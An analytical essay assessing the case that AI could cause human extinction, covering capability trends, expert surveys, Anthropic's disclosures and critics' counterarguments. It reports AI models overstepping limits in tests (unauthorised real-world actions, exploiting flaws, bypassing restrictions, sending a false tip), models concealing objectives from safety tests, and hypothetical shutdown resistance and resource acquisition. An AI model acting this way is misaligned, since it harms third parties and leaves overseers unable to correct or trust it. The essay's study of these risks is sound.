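The argument that AI could kill everyone is that AI systems are becoming more capable quickly, that training doesn't reliably give them the goals their makers intend, and that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could prevent people from correcting it. This argument doesn't depend on trusting Coxon, Hubinger or anyone else who has worked at Anthropic. Tests published in 2026 provide some evidence on all three points, but much more on speed and training than on whether people would lose control.

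### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If the pace held, a model in late 2027 could do jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

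ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time barely changed, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be as short as 12 or as long as 62. At the current rate, an error of that size amounts to little more than four months of progress.

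*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious problem. It compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work, and finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times too long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of about eighteen months if AI improves as fast on real work as on tests. But Naam finds that it improves more slowly on real work, so the delay could be much longer.

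Models also lag on tasks that call for judgement, such as deciding what to research, so a company can't hand its research over to them. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

It can still use AI to speed up the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of AI. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress.

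### Training and its failures

Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing its goals into it line by line. A coding model that is rewarded when a program passes a set of tests can fix the program or tamper with the tests, and it gets the same reward for either if the grader can't tell the difference.

The summer's incidents gave this worry some substance. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off, so this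 rate is no guide to how often an ordinary user would see such behaviour.

Anthropic reported milder cases in October, some on the websites of American government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee, and submitting a sensitive form on a real site. Fortune reported that Claude had sent a Philadelphia police site a false tip about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

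Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender reject the usual interpretation of the hacking incidents. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* ("Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype"), they argue that the real failure was poor security, and that talk of a "runaway model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They are right about responsibility. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to both a security failure and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better security would have contained the models but would not have fixed either fault.

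### Losing the ability to correct it

A model could resist being switched off without hating people or fearing death. If a company tells a model to keep its website running no matter what, preventing its own shutdown is part of the job, because switching it off might take the site down. Acquiring money, computing power or extra copies of itself would also serve the job, since these help with almost any task. A sufficiently capable model might also predict that its makers would retrain it if it resisted openly, and behave well until they could no longer do so.

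Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A safety test is much less reassuring if the model can detect it and hide how it would otherwise behave.

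Still, none of the 2026 incidents described here involved a model that defeated a determined effort to shut it down. The models mostly took forbidden shortcuts to finish assigned work. Safety advocates reply that the first clear demonstration of a permanent loss of control would come too late to be useful. That is fair, but this part of the argument therefore rests more on reasoning than on observation.

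Someone can doubt every step of the argument and still end up worried. They might see an 80% chance that AI far more capable than humans arrives within a decade, a 50% chance that its goals are badly wrong, and a 25% chance that everyone then dies. Multiplying these gives 10%, the bottom of the 10–25% range that Nolan reports for Amodei. A sceptic who put the same steps at 30%, 10% and 10% would get 0.3%. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and modest differences at each step multiply into a large disagreement about the result.

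### Pause IA and the government's commission

The most direct advocate of this case in France is Pause IA, the local branch of the international campaign PauseAI. It wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful general-purpose systems until researchers know how to make them safe. It accepts that AI has useful applications, and its demand doesn't cover tools such as software that reads mammograms.

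The government's Artificial Intelligence Commission, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, took almost the opposite approach in March 2024, urging France to invest heavily so as not to fall behind. Anyone who accepts the safety argument will see a gap in this plan, because more money and computing power make systems more capable without providing a way to control them. Each country that hurries to catch up also gives the others a reason to keep going. The commission's supporters could answer that France would have little say over the rules without an advanced AI industry. That may be true, but France would still need to decide what rules it wanted.

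The commission's members included Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who has long ridiculed fears of extinction. Both companies stood to gain from public calm about AI, and critics who ask who profits from fear of it should consider that interest too.

### Attention to present harms

The distraction argument is partly a psychological claim, which two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.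 Everyone then rated possible effects of AI.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing these immediate harms, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted people from them.

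One result in the second experiment did point towards distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

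Participants considered present harms likelier than existential ones, but rated the two about equal in impact. The similar impact ratings are strange if participants were picturing the death of everyone on Earth. Perhaps they didn't take the scenario literally, or didn't use the scale to compare the size of disasters. Either way, the experiments are better evidence of how people respond to headlines than of how they would weigh the risks after some thought.

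They also leave out how distraction would probably work at a newspaper, where front-page space is limited and an article about extinction may replace one about a welfare algorithm. The extinction headlines that participants read did not replace other headlines, since the control group saw no headlines at all. A researcher could test for displacement by counting the articles on each subject before and after an event such as Coxon's resignation.

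Legislators' time is also limited, and an experiment on the public can't show how legislators use it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The European AI Act covers both recruitment software and the most powerful general models, so one law can deal with both kinds of risk. Finding out whether work on one weakened work on the other would require studying the law's drafting history.

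Some supporters of the safety movement have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people respond more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Experts' concerns are also divided. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, while disinformation and dangerous AI capabilities each drew about 22%.

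The distraction argument is stronger against particular uses of extinction talk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that such talk could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist and explicitly plays down current harms. An executive who answers a question about biased software with a speech about superintelligence deserves the criticism. But it doesn't follow that someone who campaigns against both current harms and extinction risk is distracting anyone.

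### Warnings and commercial interests

Anthropic warned in its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Reuters had revealed the wording a month earlier, and Imperatrice (2026) reported it to French readers in *Avant son entrée en Bourse, Anthropic alerte*, two days before NVO's article appeared. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the section on risks takes up 93 of the 335 pages. Mills (2026) puts its length at 69,800 words in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

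The length means little because American law requires companies to disclose risks before they sell shares. Shareholders may sue over a risk the company left out, so lawyers have every reason to include too many. The same pages cover staff turnover and shortages of computing power. These legal pressures also make the warning poor evidence of a marketing trick. A company that sells itself as the safe choice gains little by admitting that it may become worse at telling whether its models are safe, although Ortutay writes that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is "in some ways" Anthropic's main selling point.

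Amodei's political proposals are harder to judge. When he called for a slowdown in September and his rivals agreed, Baba Aissa (2026) asked in *« Dario a raison »* what this strange unity might conceal. In November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his plan, companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

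Parts of Amodei's proposal could help Anthropic against its competitors. A company worth hundreds of billions can afford risk assessments that a start-up may not be able to, and a waiting period that applies to everyone preserves the leader's advantage. But if Anthropic cared only about profit, it would be odd for it to want the government to be able to block its next training run. A suspicious reader might say that Amodei can safely ask for such a power because he doesn't expect Congress to grant it. Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill, especially over the clauses that would hurt its business most, would be better evidence of its motives than an essay.

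Coxon gave up his job, and Pause IA has no model to sell and wants the whole industry to stop. Commercial motives don't explain their warnings, although people can be sincere and wrong, and a dramatic resignation brings fame. Independent evaluators would be the best source if companies let them publish what they see, but Anthropic doesn't fully allow this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, so outsiders can't check the twofold acceleration.

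### The TESCREAL argument

Torres and Gebru object to the ideas behind AI development as well as to the companies. According to Brennan, Torres regards TESCREAL as a secular religion in which people build heaven themselves, and fears, like other critics of longtermism, that its believers would use almost any means to protect it. On this view, fear of AI and enthusiasm for it come from the same rich subculture, which both creates the danger and proposes the rescue.

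Brennan grants that the label can help an outsider see what the two sides share. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to the deaths of sick people whom AI could have saved. Both assume that the human mind isn't unique and that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that voters should choose their leaders. But nobody could tell from the label which of the two men wants AI research to stop.

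Brennan also complains that Torres treats thought experiments as plans. Philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, and few act on their conclusions. Effective altruists do act on some of theirs, and Brennan admits that this is the source of the danger. But most of the actions Torres objects to are ordinary, such as raising money and advising governments. Brennan deals too quickly with Bankman-Fried, though. Effective altruists condemned his fraud once it came out, but that doesn't settle whether their reasoning about large stakes had encouraged him to gamble.

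The TESCREAL argument is useful in showing why the number of people who hold a belief can be weak evidence for it. A hundred people who read the same blogs and attend the same parties haven't reached their views independently. But the origin of a belief can't make it false, and the argument has no bearing on what Claude did in nine of 43 test runs. Anyone can assess those results, whatever they think of space colonization.

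Torres, one of Yudkowsky's fiercest critics, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so the two want much the same thing from governments. Brennan accuses Torres of ignoring what enforcing a moratorium would involve, then spends much of the essay attacking Torres's hostility to economic growth. Even if Brennan is right on both points, Silicon Valley's philosophers may still have too much influence.

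### Unproven and refuted

A lack of proof isn't enough to support Pouré's claim of refutation in NVO. Researchers would have to show that sufficiently capable AI can't arrive within ten years, that people will be able to control it, or that an uncontrolled system couldn't kill everyone. Naam's data and METR's judgement tasks are reasons to expect slower progress, but neither comes close to ruling out the arrival of such AI within ten years.

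Experts haven't settled the matter either, which suggests that research has not refuted the risk. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the top misconception was that catastrophe is impossible. Another thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

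A more modest version of Pouré's claim is correct. Nobody has shown that AI will kill everyone within ten years, or even that it probably will. Hubinger made a weaker claim, that the chance is more than 10%. If everyone is alive in 2036, as he expected, that will hardly count against his estimate.

This makes his forecast nearly impossible to test directly, which is a weakness, since anyone can assign a 10% chance to any disaster. Nearer predictions are easier to check. If companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the speed. The argument about goals would be much weaker if new training methods eliminated behaviour like that of Mythos 5 and kept doing so as models grew more capable, and stronger if models concealed more in tests.
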